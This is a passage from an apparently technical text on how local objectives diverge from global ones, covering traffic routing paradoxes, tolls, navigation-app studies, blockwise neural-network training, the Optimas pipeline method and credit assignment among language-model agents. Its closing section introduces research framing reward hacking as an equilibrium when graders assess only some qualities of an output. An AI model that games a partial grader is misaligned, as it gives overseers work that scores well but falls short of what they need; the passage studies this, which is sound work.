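Both of the other states Pareto-dominate the 80-minute equilibrium. If everyone ignored the shortcut, each driver would save 15 minutes, and at the optimum even the slower drivers would save 12.5 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Closing the shortcut achieves most of the possible gain. Letting only 500 drivers use it would save another 19 seconds on average, but would add 2.5 minutes to each of the other 3,500 drivers' trips.

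*The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) points out that the paradox occurs only where users choose their routes independently. It also depends on the shape of the network. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) cites a theorem by Igal Milchtaich for networks of two-way roads with one origin and one destination. The paradox cannot occur in such a network if it consists only of roads joined end to end or side by side, but it can occur in any other network of this type. Braess's network allows the paradox because it includes the link between A and B.

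### How large the loss can be

Delays are linear if the time on each road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic, as in both examples above. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that with linear delays, the total time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total, however large or complex the network. The ratio is exactly 4/3 in Pigou's two-road example.

The proof is short. Let f be the traffic on a road at equilibrium, g the traffic on the same road at the optimum, and c(x) = ax + b the time it takes with traffic x, where a and b are not negative. First freeze every road's time at its equilibrium value. At these times every driver is already on a fastest route, so moving drivers to their optimal routes cannot reduce the total:

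Σ f · c(f) ≤ Σ g · c(f)

Any real saving must therefore come from roads that speed up when traffic leaves them. On one road, g drivers each save c(f) − c(g), and

g · (c(f) − c(g)) = a · g · (f − g) ≤ a · f²/4 ≤ f · c(f)/4

because g · (f − g) is largest when g is half of f. Adding up the roads, the speed-up can save at most a quarter of the equilibrium total. The optimum is therefore at least 3/4 of the equilibrium total, which is the same as saying that the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the optimum.

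The figure of a quarter depends on travel time rising in a straight line with traffic. On real roads, traffic slows little until the road is nearly full and then slows sharply, so a small reduction in traffic can save a lot of time. Suppose Pigou's fast road took x⁴ hours instead of x. Everyone would still use it at equilibrium, and the trip would still take an hour. But if a third of the drivers moved to the slow road, the time on the fast road would drop to about 12 minutes and the average to about 28. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) gives the worst-case ratio of equilibrium to optimal travel time as about 1.63 for quadratic delays and 2.15 for quartic ones. Researchers have proposed quartic delays as a reasonable model of road traffic. As the power rises, the ratio grows without limit, because moving a very small share of drivers off the fast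 road could cut its travel time almost to zero.

### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

A driver who joins a road with traffic x spends c(x) on it and also delays everyone already there. If c′(x) is the rate at which the road slows as traffic increases, the delay to others is x · c′(x). A *marginal-cost toll* charges the driver the money value of that delay. The driver then minimises

c(x) + x · c′(x)

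which is the rate at which the total time on the road, x · c(x), rises with traffic. The toll leaves the choice of route to the driver and repairs the local proxy, much as a difference reward does for a learning agent. On Pigou's fast road the toll is worth x hours, so the road costs 2x in all, and drivers stop switching to it when 2x = 1, at the optimal even split.

In these models, drivers who pay the tolls cannot get stuck at an inferior equilibrium, unlike the agents in the climbing game. Total travel time is a convex function of the traffic on each road, so the reasoning behind Radner's result for teams applies, with travel time to minimise instead of a payoff to maximise.

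Drivers may still dislike the toll, with some reason. In Pigou's example, those on the fast road now drive for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half-hour, while those on the slow road drive for an hour. Time and toll together still come to an hour for everyone, so the whole gain is in the toll revenue. In Braess's network, the toll on each congestible road is worth 22.5 minutes, which raises the combined total on every route in use to 90 minutes, 10 more than without any toll. The revenue is worth about 25.3 minutes per driver, so the total falls to 64.7 minutes only if the city gives the money back or spends it on something the drivers value equally.

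The calculation also assumes that a minute is worth the same amount of money to everyone. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, note the common objection that richer drivers can ignore a charge that forces poorer ones to change their plans. They report that reviews of real schemes find that benefits exceed costs, but that these schemes work mainly by reducing car trips, which depends heavily on public transport. A successful toll is therefore weak evidence that the same traffic had been using the wrong roads.

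### Asking drivers to accept a slightly slower route

A navigation app could try to recommend the optimal routes without tolls or payments. But the optimum can treat drivers with the same origin and destination very differently. In Pigou's example, half of them take twice as long as the other half. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Optimality in Routing*, prove that one driver's time at the optimum can approach three times another's with linear delays, and 31 times with quartic delays. In their model, each driver is a whole unit of traffic, not a negligible fraction. Drivers who noticed such differences would probably stop following the advice.

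Drivers can sometimes all save time if each accepts a slightly slower route than the best one available. Cheng and Jiang imagine a trip through ten copies of Pigou's network in a row. At equilibrium everyone takes the fast road every time, and the trip lasts 10 hours. Suppose an app assigns each driver to exactly one slow road, with a tenth of the drivers on each. Every fast road then carries 90 per cent of the traffic and takes 0.9 hours, so each driver's trip lasts 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. A driver who ignored the app and stayed on the fast roads would take 9 hours. Each driver who follows the app therefore takes a route about 1 per cent slower than the best one available, but the trip is 9 per cent shorter than at equilibrium.

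More generally, they show that if drivers accept routes slower by a small fraction ε, and delays are polynomials of degree d, total travel time can fall by at most a fraction of about √(dε). With a tolerance of 1 per cent and linear delays, the limit is about 10 per cent. The same tolerance can also raise the total by about as much if the app steers drivers badly. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modelled central routing in real cities, varying the weight given to the social good, and found that a moderate weight was enough for significant time savings.

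Carissimo and colleagues tried a more manipulative method on simulated drivers in Braess's network. Each driver was a program that received recommendations and gradually learned which route worked best after each one. A central program could steer the drivers to the optimum by choosing the recommendations strategically. Fully rational drivers would not have responded, because advice alone cannot change the equilibrium in games of this kind where each driver's effect on traffic is negligible. It is unclear whether commuters with phones behave more like the learning programs or the fully rational drivers.

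### The Singapore study

Monnot and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the price of anarchy in a real city. In 2016, almost 50,000 students in Singapore wore sensors that tracked their movements for several days. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 32,588 morning trips to school by 15,875 students. They divided the total recorded travel time by the total time Google's directions service gave for the best routes, using both heavy and light traffic conditions for car trips.

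| | Heavy-traffic comparison | Light-traffic comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Car trips only | 1.40 | 1.94 |
| Public transport only | about 1 | about 1 |

This ratio, called the empirical price of anarchy, is estimated at between 1.11 and 1.22. The overall figures are low largely because many students took buses and trains, for which the recorded and recommended times were nearly equal.

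The difficulty with these ratios is the denominator. Google's best time in heavy traffic is for the fastest route open to one more driver, given what everyone else is doing. In Pigou's equilibrium that would be 1 hour, the same as the recorded trip, so the ratio would be 1 although the true price of anarchy is 4/3. The heavy-traffic figure can therefore miss the delay that drivers impose on each other, and mostly reflects detours, stops and poor route choices. The light-traffic figure comes from a Sunday at 7 a.m., when many of the other drivers are at home. Rerouting weekday traffic could not make the roads that empty, so this figure probably exaggerates the possible gain.

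Monnot and colleagues note that their results are close to theoretical values such as 4/3. This is weak support for the theory, because 4/3 is the worst case for an equilibrium compared with a true optimum, and they had not computed a true optimum.

The data are better suited to testing whether the students were at an equilibrium. Monnot and colleagues compared students who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time and by the same mode of transport. Those who were not the fastest in their group took 6 minutes longer than the fastest on average, with a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds, after the researchers removed the most extreme 5 per cent. Among students who used the same mode every day, about 94 per cent also kept to the same route, though some could apparently have found a quicker way to school.

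A separate study of roads in eastern Massachusetts, which Monnot and colleagues describe, came closer to the definition. Its researchers used recorded speeds and road capacities to estimate how much traffic slows each road and where people wanted to go. From these estimates they calculated an average price of anarchy of about 1.5. The calculation uses a real system optimum, but that optimum is only as accurate as the estimated delays, including those for traffic levels never observed on a given road.

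### Google's rerouting experiment

Google researchers instead changed the traffic, in a six-month experiment across ten large American cities that *Nature Cities* published in June 2026. In *The power of collaboration*, Arora and Kreidieh (2026) explain that the team chose about 100 frequently congested road segments in each city. On treatment days, Google Maps penalised these segments when choosing routes, and so sent drivers along alternatives with similar travel times. Treatment days alternated with control days, when it gave its usual directions. The change affected under 2 per cent of observed trips.

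Median speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the targeted segments. They rose by about 0.35 per cent across all the affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, and by 0.5 per cent at peak times. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes a report by the news site SFGate that travel times fell by 0.7 per cent, and that speeds rose by about 4.6 per cent on the targeted roads in cities such as Los Angeles, where the team had chosen highways.

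This is good evidence of cause and effect. The design compares each city with itself on nearby days, and the gains went to all drivers on the roads, whether or not they used Google Maps. The improvement also shows that ordinary routing had left these cities with worse traffic flow than they could have had, but not how much worse. The team tested one small change and did not compare it with an optimum, so a saving of 0.7 per cent is compatible with a gap of 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

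An experiment that alternates days can't measure how people would respond to a permanent change. Alexandre Bayen, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the study, told SFGate that a large improvement would encourage more people to drive until the roads were as slow as before. The team therefore kept the intervention small. If faster roads attracted new trips, total travel time would become a worse measure of success, since the people making those trips presumably value them.

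Rerouting also raises a question of consent, because a driver who receives a route of "similar" length may be giving up a minute for the benefit of strangers. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the rerouted drivers or the city authorities.

### Whether navigation apps make congestion worse

Gollapudi and colleagues write that most navigation services look for the best route for the person who asked. This should bring traffic closer to the selfish equilibrium, which may be worse than what ill-informed drivers had produced on their own. Research at Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies, then directed by Bayen, found that such apps can help an individual and still increase congestion overall (summarised in Planetizen, 2018). Residents of some neighbourhoods have complained of traffic cutting through their streets, and the flow on one exit from Interstate 210 near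 Los Angeles tripled between 2014 and 2017, probably because of the apps.

Saray and colleagues studied the value of ignorance directly. In their model each driver is unsure whether a road is fast or slow, and plans with a weighted average of the two possible times. The weight on the wrong type of road is α/2, so α = 0 means perfect knowledge and α = 1 means complete ignorance. In Pigou's example a share α/2 of the drivers then takes the slow road, and the average time is

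1 − (α/2) · (1 − α/2)

Any ignorance helps, and completely ignorant drivers divide evenly and reach the optimum of 3/4.

They then simulated large grids with a random mixture of fast and slow roads. A little ignorance reduced the average time for every mixture, and the best level was about α = 2/3. At this level, the drivers' mistakes have almost the same effect as marginal-cost tolls. A fast road with traffic x appears to take (1 + 2x)/3 and a slow one (2 + x)/3. Every route across the grid has the same number of roads, so subtracting 1/3 from each road's time and tripling the result doesn't change which route looks fastest. This gives 2x for a fast road and 1 + x for a slow one, while the costs with tolls would be 2x and 1. The extra x hardly matters in a large grid because each slow road carries very little traffic.

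The benefit was at most about 5 per cent, and completely ignorant drivers did much worse than well-informed ones in most of the large grids. Real drivers without an app also make mistakes that help nobody, such as heading towards a road closed by an accident.

In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Google researchers Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app's users saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their carbon dioxide emissions. Among users whose route the app changed, the savings were 12.5 and 3.4 per cent. These averages cover only users, so they don't show whether other drivers lost time. The simulation also used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were unusually quiet and drivers had less effect on one another.

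Simulations suggest that both sides may be right, depending on how many drivers use navigation apps. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics on a transportation network* (2024) reports that traffic flowed best when 30 to 60 per cent of drivers followed routes that adjusted to conditions. In its model, congestion spreads from road to road like an infection, and it spread least relative to recovery when 40 per cent of drivers followed such routes.

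Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using real route recommendations from several services. They raised the share of drivers following a service from zero to 100 per cent in steps of 10, while the other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with some random error. In heavy traffic, emissions fell at first as more drivers used a service. In Rome they later rose again, and at full adoption they were 2.2 per cent higher with Google Maps and 9.1 per cent higher with Bing Maps than with no users. In Milan, by contrast, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent at full adoption.

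They attribute the pattern to the services sending more drivers onto the same major roads. At full adoption, the number of road segments in use fell by up to 14 per cent. Rome's major roads were already busy, whereas Milan's had room to spare. But the simulation may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers asked each service for routes based on typical traffic. The simulated services therefore kept sending drivers into jams that real ones would have detected and tried to avoid.

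TomTom's eco-routing service, which weighs fuel consumption against travel time, produced much the same pattern of emissions as the others. It chooses an economical route for each driver but doesn't count the fuel that other drivers burn in the traffic that driver helps to create.

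## AI systems trained one part at a time

The designers of an AI system choose the target of every part, whereas drivers have their own aims. Designers can avoid local proxies by training the whole system on its final result, and they usually do. Sometimes this takes too much memory, or the system includes search tools and other programs that the usual training method can't adjust. Designers may then give each part its own target, as they have done with blocks of a single neural network and with pipelines of language models and tools.

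### Neural networks divided into blocks

A neural network that classifies images passes each image through many layers of calculation, and the last layer gives the answer. In *end-to-end training*, a program compares this answer with the correct one and works backwards through the layers to find how much each adjustable number, or weight, contributed to the error. It then changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

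In backpropagation, the program has to store the results of every layer until it has worked back to the first, and the early layers must wait for the later ones before they can be updated. *Greedy local training* avoids both problems. Engineers cut the network into blocks, attach a small temporary classifier to the end of each, and train each block only to make its own classifier accurate. No error signal passes back from one block to the previous one. The global target is the accuracy of the whole network, and each early block's local proxy is the accuracy of its temporary classifier.

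In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) compared end-to-end and greedy training of a standard 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After end-to-end training, the network misclassified 7.4 per cent of new images. After greedy training, it misclassified 10.3 per cent when split into two blocks and 24.6 per cent when split into sixteen.

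### How a block loses what later blocks need

Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, give a simple example with two classes of points in a plane. One class lies on a circle of radius 3, mostly on the right, and the other on a circle of radius 1 with the same centre, mostly on the left. The first block can only stretch, shrink or rotate the plane, and its temporary classifier can only divide the plane with a straight line. The classifier can best separate the classes by how far left or right each point is. Height doesn't help, and training includes a standard penalty on large weights, so the block gradually shrinks every point's height to zero.

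The point (−0.5, 2.96) is on the outer circle and (−0.5, 0.87) is on the inner one. A later block could have separated them by their distance from the centre, but the first block flattens the plane and puts both points in the same place. After that, no later block can separate them. More generally, a layer's output can't contain more information about the correct class than its input did.

Wang and colleagues looked for this loss in their trained networks by attaching three kinds of test model to the layers. A linear classifier showed how easy the classes were to separate at each layer. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the original image, to show how much of it remained. A new, larger classifier estimated how much class information remained in any form, including forms the linear classifier couldn't use.

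After the first block or two, the classes were much easier to separate in the greedily trained networks than in the end-to-end network. Later blocks in the greedily trained networks added little, and the end-to-end network overtook them. Information about both the image and the class had dropped sharply in the first few blocks of the greedily trained networks, whereas in the end-to-end network information about the image declined gradually and information about the class stayed level.

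These measurements are indirect, since a test model may fail to find information that is still there. An experiment by Sakamoto and Sato provides a check. They trained a 50-layer network greedily and reached 89.9 per cent accuracy on the same collection. Keeping the early layers and retraining all the later ones end to end raised accuracy only to 90.8 per cent. Training the whole network end to end gave 94.8 per cent, so most of the lost accuracy was due to the early layers.

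This loss of information is a proxy gap rather than a coordination failure, because an early block's score doesn't depend on what later blocks do. The early block would lose the same information however well later blocks could have used it.

### Rewarding blocks for keeping information

Wang and colleagues changed what each block except the last has to minimise. Their information-preserving loss, called InfoPro, is

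λ₁ · (error in reconstructing the image) + λ₂ · (error in predicting the class)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the engineers choose. The reconstruction term penalises a block for losing parts of the image. On its own it would be useless, because a block could minimise it by copying the image unchanged. In tests with four blocks, the first did better with a low weight on predicting the class and the third with a higher one.

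The table gives error rates for the 32-layer network. For comparison, end-to-end training gives an error rate of 7.4 per cent. The contrastive loss in the last row trains a block to produce similar outputs for images of the same class.

| What each early block minimises | 2 blocks | 4 blocks | 8 blocks | 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class error, with a simple classifier | 10.3 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 24.6 |
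| Class error, with a larger classifier | 8.7 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 16.2 |
| Class error and reconstruction error | 8.1 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 14.2 |
| Contrastive loss and reconstruction error | 7.8 | 8.6 | 11.1 | 12.8 |

With sixteen blocks, the full method removes about two-thirds of the extra error. Most of this improvement comes from the larger temporary classifier, which reduces the error by 8.4 points. Adding the reconstruction term reduces it by another 2 points. A larger classifier can use information in more complicated forms, so training puts less pressure on the block to simplify its output right away. Sakamoto and Sato saw a similar effect in a small network, whose first layer stopped losing information during training when they gave it a two-layer classifier.

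They also tried to preserve information by rewarding every layer for staying statistically dependent on the image. The dependence rose throughout the network, but accuracy fell. In their end-to-end networks, the middle layers compressed the image while the last layers kept the information relevant to its class. Giving every layer the same local objective did not produce this difference between layers.

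With only two blocks, InfoPro could match end-to-end training on a much harder task, classifying photographs from the large ImageNet collection. A 152-layer network had an error of 21.5 per cent with InfoPro and 21.6 per cent with end-to-end training, and InfoPro used 41 per cent less memory.

### Local training in 2025 and 2026

Local training has improved since then, but end-to-end training is still standard. *InfoPro*, a later journal article by much the same group (Wang, Ni and colleagues), extends the method to newer kinds of network and twelve vision benchmarks, and reports results that match or beat end-to-end training. *MAN++* (2025) still describes a significant gap for local methods in general. Its method narrows the gap by passing slowly updated weights between neighbouring blocks.

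Language models show the same pattern as the image classifiers. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) divided models with about 125 million and 400 million weights into two or four blocks and trained each block to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In every design they tested, using four blocks instead of two more than doubled the gap to end-to-end training. On a geometric average, the best four-block version of the larger model gave the correct next token about 6 per cent less probability than the end-to-end model.

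The blocks after the first barely improved the predictions, a pattern Moon and colleagues call representation myopia. Training the first block to also predict the token after next helped, perhaps because this preserved information that later blocks could use. Adding the same task to the later blocks made the final model worse. The best four-block design almost halved the memory each machine needed, but its temporary predictors added 48 per cent to the training computation, which the comparison leaves out. These models are also tiny by current standards.

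One of their local objectives that failed required each block to pick out its own later output from a set of alternatives, which should have encouraged it to encode what was coming next in the text. At first the alternatives came from the same text, and the block solved the task by encoding only the position of each token. The researchers then drew the alternatives from the same position in other texts and restored next-token prediction as a second objective. The block then encoded position together with clues about which document it was processing. With two blocks, this design performed worse than the simplest design did with four.

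Wider layers may lose less information because they have more room to keep it. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained four-layer image networks greedily, one layer at a time, freezing each layer before starting the next. End-to-end training was better in narrow networks, but at 32 times the standard width greedy training did better in all three runs, partly because the end-to-end networks got worse late in training. In one run, end-to-end accuracy peaked at 77.4 per cent and fell to 75.4, while the greedy network stayed close to its peak of 78.3.

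Both kinds of network were trained to minimise a loss that doesn't use the class labels, and the widest end-to-end networks reached a lower loss but were less accurate. End-to-end training removes the gap between each layer's target and the network's loss, but that loss may be a poor proxy.

Training all the blocks at once is also difficult because every change to one block alters the inputs of the next. *The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) analyses this problem for the Forward-Forward algorithm, which trains each layer to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. Near the starting weights, and under some technical conditions, a single layer's loss falls steadily to its local minimum if the other layers stay fixed. When all the layers learn together, the proof guarantees only that the average loss comes within a certain distance of the minimum. The layers might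 do better than this bound, but in an experiment the loss fell quickly and then levelled off.

### Optimas

Many AI products are pipelines in which several models and tools pass work to one another. One pipeline for answering questions has a language model that rewrites the question, another that extracts search terms, a search tool that retrieves passages, a third model that writes hints and a fourth that writes the answer. Backpropagation can't train the whole pipeline end to end because gradients don't pass through text and search results. Engineers could instead test changes on the whole pipeline, but each test requires a full run, and there are many combinations of prompts, models and settings.

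Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, give each part a learned local reward. If R is the score of the pipeline's final result, xₖ is the input to part k, and y and y′ are two possible outputs of that part, its local reward rₖ should satisfy

rₖ(xₖ, y) ≥ rₖ(xₖ, y′) ⟹ E[R | y] ≥ E[R | y′]

The averages E are over the random behaviour of the downstream parts, which keep their current settings. This is a looser form of local–global alignment than difference rewards provide, because an Optimas reward only has to rank the outputs correctly, while a difference reward rises by exactly as much as the global reward.

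To learn this order, Optimas runs the pipeline as far as part k and has the part produce two different outputs from the same input. It then runs the downstream parts on each output, several times if their behaviour is random, and averages the final scores. The output with the higher average becomes y⁺ and the other y⁻. Many such pairs train a language model to score outputs, by minimising

−log σ(rₖ(xₖ, y⁺) − rₖ(xₖ, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

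This loss is 0.13 if the better output scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the better output scores 2 points lower. All the parts share one scoring model, but each part has its own final layer.

Once the rewards are ready, Optimas repeats four steps.

1. It picks a part at random.
2. It looks for a change that raises that part's local reward. For a prompt, it writes several candidates and keeps the one with the highest average reward. For a model with adjustable weights, it uses reinforcement learning. For a choice of model or setting, it samples the options and favours those with higher rewards.
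3. It runs the changed pipeline on a small validation set, and accepts the change only if the true global reward goes up.
4. After an accepted change, it collects new pairs and re-fits the local rewards, reusing some of the old pairs.

### What Optimas gained

Wu and colleagues tested the method on five pipelines. TextGrad and DSPy are two established methods for improving prompts. Scores are out of 100, and the last column gives the reported relative gain over the best alternative, which was not always TextGrad or DSPy.

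| Pipeline | Task | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | predict a shopper's next item | 20.9 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 14.3% |
| PubMedQA | answer medical research questions | 57.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 | 1.8% |
| STaRK-Prime | search a biomedical database | 41.3 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 22.1% |
| HotpotQA | answer questions that need several sources | 24.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 12.4% |
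| BigCodeBench | write working programs | 35.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 | 9.0% |

The average gain is 11.92 per cent, with a similar number of full pipeline runs. Optimas was the only method that improved all five pipelines, but some of the test sets were small. The Amazon test had 99 shoppers, so a score of 24.2 means 24 correct predictions, and a gain of 14.3 per cent means only three more correct predictions than 21. The Amazon comparison also favours Optimas because TextGrad and DSPy changed only the last part's prompt, while Optimas could also train the two models before it. The gain may therefore come partly from having more to adjust.

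The learned rewards agreed with the global reward on 78 per cent of pairs, ranging from 65 per cent on PubMedQA to 91 per cent on BigCodeBench. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to judge the same kind of outputs, did no better than chance. In separate tests on two of the pipelines, more accurate local rewards led to larger global gains, and the least accurate ones could make the pipeline worse.

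Even a good local reward can peak at a slightly different setting from the global reward. In the HotpotQA pipeline, the search tool's local reward was highest when it retrieved 5 passages, while the global reward was highest at 10. The mismatch had little effect, since the global reward was 0.360 at 5 passages and 0.365 at 10.

The same pipeline's answer-writing model had a local reward that favoured short answers, so Optimas changed the model's prompt to ask for no more than ten words. The global reward rose from 0.32 to 0.36. This worked because correct answers in HotpotQA are usually short. The same reward could favour worse answers to questions that need longer ones.

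### Why the local rewards go stale

Suppose a pipeline has a note-taker that summarises documents and an answerer that reads the notes. The notes can be in prose or in a table, and the answerer's prompt can be written for either format. These invented scores give the percentage of questions the pipeline answers correctly.

| | Answerer's prompt suits prose | Answerer's prompt suits tables |
|---|---|---|
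| Notes in prose | 60 | 30 |
| Notes in a table | 30 | 80 |

The pipeline starts with prose notes and an answerer prompt that suits tables, so it scores 30. The note-taker's local reward should be higher for tables than for prose, because switching to tables would raise the score to 80. Suppose Optimas happens to pick the answerer first and changes its prompt to suit prose, which raises the score to 60. The note-taker's reward is now wrong because it is still higher for tables, although switching to them would return the score to 30.

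An update can also make the rewards of downstream parts unreliable. If the note-taker changes its style, the answerer's reward has to score answers to a kind of note that its training pairs didn't include. Wu and colleagues describe both effects and point out that the errors accumulate as the pipeline changes. Re-fitting the rewards corrects them, much as a lender might retrain a model after its own decisions have changed who applies for loans.

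The global target is still the share of correct answers, so none of this is target drift. The best combination is still a table with a prompt that suits tables. Only the best choice for one part has changed, because another part has changed.

The check on the true global reward would stop the note-taker from switching to tables and lowering the score to 30. But it doesn't identify a better change, so stale rewards would still waste runs on proposals that fail the check. The check is also noisy because it uses only 20 inputs. On a task with right and wrong answers, one lucky answer adds 5 percentage points, which could get a useless change accepted.

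Re-fitting used about 100 of the 313 full runs that Optimas needed on the Amazon pipeline. The closest test of whether re-fitting helps varied the number of new inputs used for each re-fit on HotpotQA. The final score was 27.7 with 10 inputs, 28.2 with 20, 26.6 with 30 and 25.3 with 40. This suggests that a small number is enough, but the test doesn't measure the effect of skipping re-fitting. The differences may also be noise, since the score was 28.2 with 3 candidate prompts, 19.5 with 5 and 29.7 with 7.

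### What the convergence theorem promises

Wu and colleagues prove that Optimas converges to a component-wise maximum. If l(v) is the average global reward with settings v, vₖ is the setting of part k, and v₋ₖ is the settings of all the others, the final settings v* satisfy

l(v*) ≥ l(vₖ, v*₋ₖ) for every part k and every alternative vₖ

The score of 60 in the example is a component-wise maximum, because changing either the notes or the prompt alone would lower it to 30. Optimas would stay there, just as the learners in the climbing game stayed at 7.

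This could happen even if the local rewards were accurate. The alignment condition compares the note-taker's outputs while holding the answerer's current prompt fixed, and if that prompt suits prose, prose notes are better. Re-fitting therefore makes each part's reward accurate for the current pipeline, even though a different pipeline might score higher. The check on the global reward doesn't help either, because getting from 60 to 80 one part at a time means first accepting a score of 30.

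The pipeline's final score can depend on chance. If Optimas had picked the note-taker first, it would have switched the note-taker to tables, and the score would have gone straight from 30 to 80. An engineer could reduce the risk by running Optimas several times from different starting points, or by letting it change both prompts together before checking the score. But the number of possible joint changes grows quickly with the number of parts, and local rewards were meant to avoid such a large search.

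The proof also assumes that the local rewards are perfectly aligned, that each part has a single best setting for any given settings of the others, and that Optimas finds it. In practice, Optimas tried only a few candidate prompts at a time, so it might stop before reaching even a component-wise maximum. Wu and colleagues add that Optimas would reach the global maximum if, roughly, the reward also had a clear upward slope everywhere except at its highest value. A choice between two prompts has no slope, so this result gives little reason to expect a global maximum in most of their pipelines.

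### Credit among language-model agents

A learned reward becomes outdated because it summarises runs of an earlier version of the pipeline. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *The Trace Is the State* by using the results of new runs directly. Their method, C3, is for teams of language-model agents that communicate through a shared text record. It goes back to a point in the record, substitutes several alternative messages, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. A message's credit is the average final score of the runs that follow it minus the average for the alternatives. C3 repeats this process with the current agents in each round of training.

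To test the credits, Chen and colleagues compared C3's ranking of messages with a reference ranking based on 16 new runs per message. With four runs per message, C3's rank correlation with the reference was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same runs to predict each message's value had a correlation of 0.29. A two-agent mathematics team trained with the credits solved 82.8 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a standard test, compared with 74.5 per cent for teams trained on a single score for the whole run and 69.3 per cent for teams trained with a critic.

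C3 ranks messages less reliably in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues divided the runs for each opening message into two halves and compared how the two halves ranked the messages. The correlation was 0.64 for a team of two agents but 0.01 for a chain of ten, where the choice of opening message made almost no difference to the final score. The method also needs a complete record. If an agent changes a live website, for example, restoring the text doesn't restore the website.

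An approach that needs less computation is to compare the team's result with what it would have achieved without a given agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, applied it to pairs in which a "Thinker" writes out some reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone, which is in effect a difference reward whose default action is silence. A Thinker that adds nothing therefore receives no credit, whereas a shared reward would give it as much as the Solver. The Solver needs a different rule because there would be no answer to score without the Solver.

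In one set of tests, the method beat a shared reward on MATH500 by 1 to 2.2 points for all four models. But on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, one model's score fell from 57.5 to 45 per cent, a difference of five problems. The method also used more computation than the shared reward.

In larger teams, an agent's value may depend on which others are present, so *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over the different groups it could join. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, notes that training can also become unstable if very different agents are all compared with the same average reward.

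These methods can give each agent more accurate credit, but they don't by themselves remove the trap in the note-taking example. If the answerer's prompt suits prose, C3 would correctly measure a score of 60 with prose notes and 30 with tables, and would train the note-taker to keep writing prose. Li and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, updating one agent at a time never lowers the team's score, but a team that stays at 60 meets that guarantee.

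## A model graded on only some of the qualities that matter

Unlike a coordination failure, a proxy gap can occur in a system with only one part. A single worker or AI model can fall short of the global target because its grader rewards only some of the qualities that matter. Economists worked out the main consequences long before developers began training language models on graded answers.

### Holmstrom and Milgrom's multi-task model

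Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills the tests covered.

In the model, a *principal*, such as a school, employs an *agent*, such as a teacher, who divides effort among several tasks. The principal can't observe the effort but can tie the agent's pay to noisy measures of some of the results. In the main version, the burden on the agent depends only on total effort, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others.

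Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort and puts a units into one task and b into another. The true value of the work is √a + √b, so each extra unit on a task adds less than the one before.

| What the grader rewards | a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| √a | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| √a + ½√b | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| √a + √b | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

In the middle row, the agent stops moving effort between tasks when an extra unit earns the same reward on either one. This happens when 1/(2√a) = 1/(4√b), or a = 4b. A reward that ignores b loses 29 per cent of the achievable value, while one that gives b half its proper weight loses only 5 per cent.

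Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the principal can measure some of the work well. If a teacher would put in the 10 units of effort anyway and divide them as the school asked, a fixed wage would produce 4.47 and a bonus based only on a would produce 3.16. The bonus might also make the teacher work harder, but total effort would have to double to 20 units before √a reached 4.47. Another remedy is to divide the work between two people, giving one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the rest.

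### Wang and Huang's equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI systems. They begin with five axioms.

1. The quality of an output has N dimensions, where N is at least 2.
2. The evaluation covers only K dimensions, where K is less than N.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
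5. In an agent with several tools, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does a fixed share of the pairs of tools.

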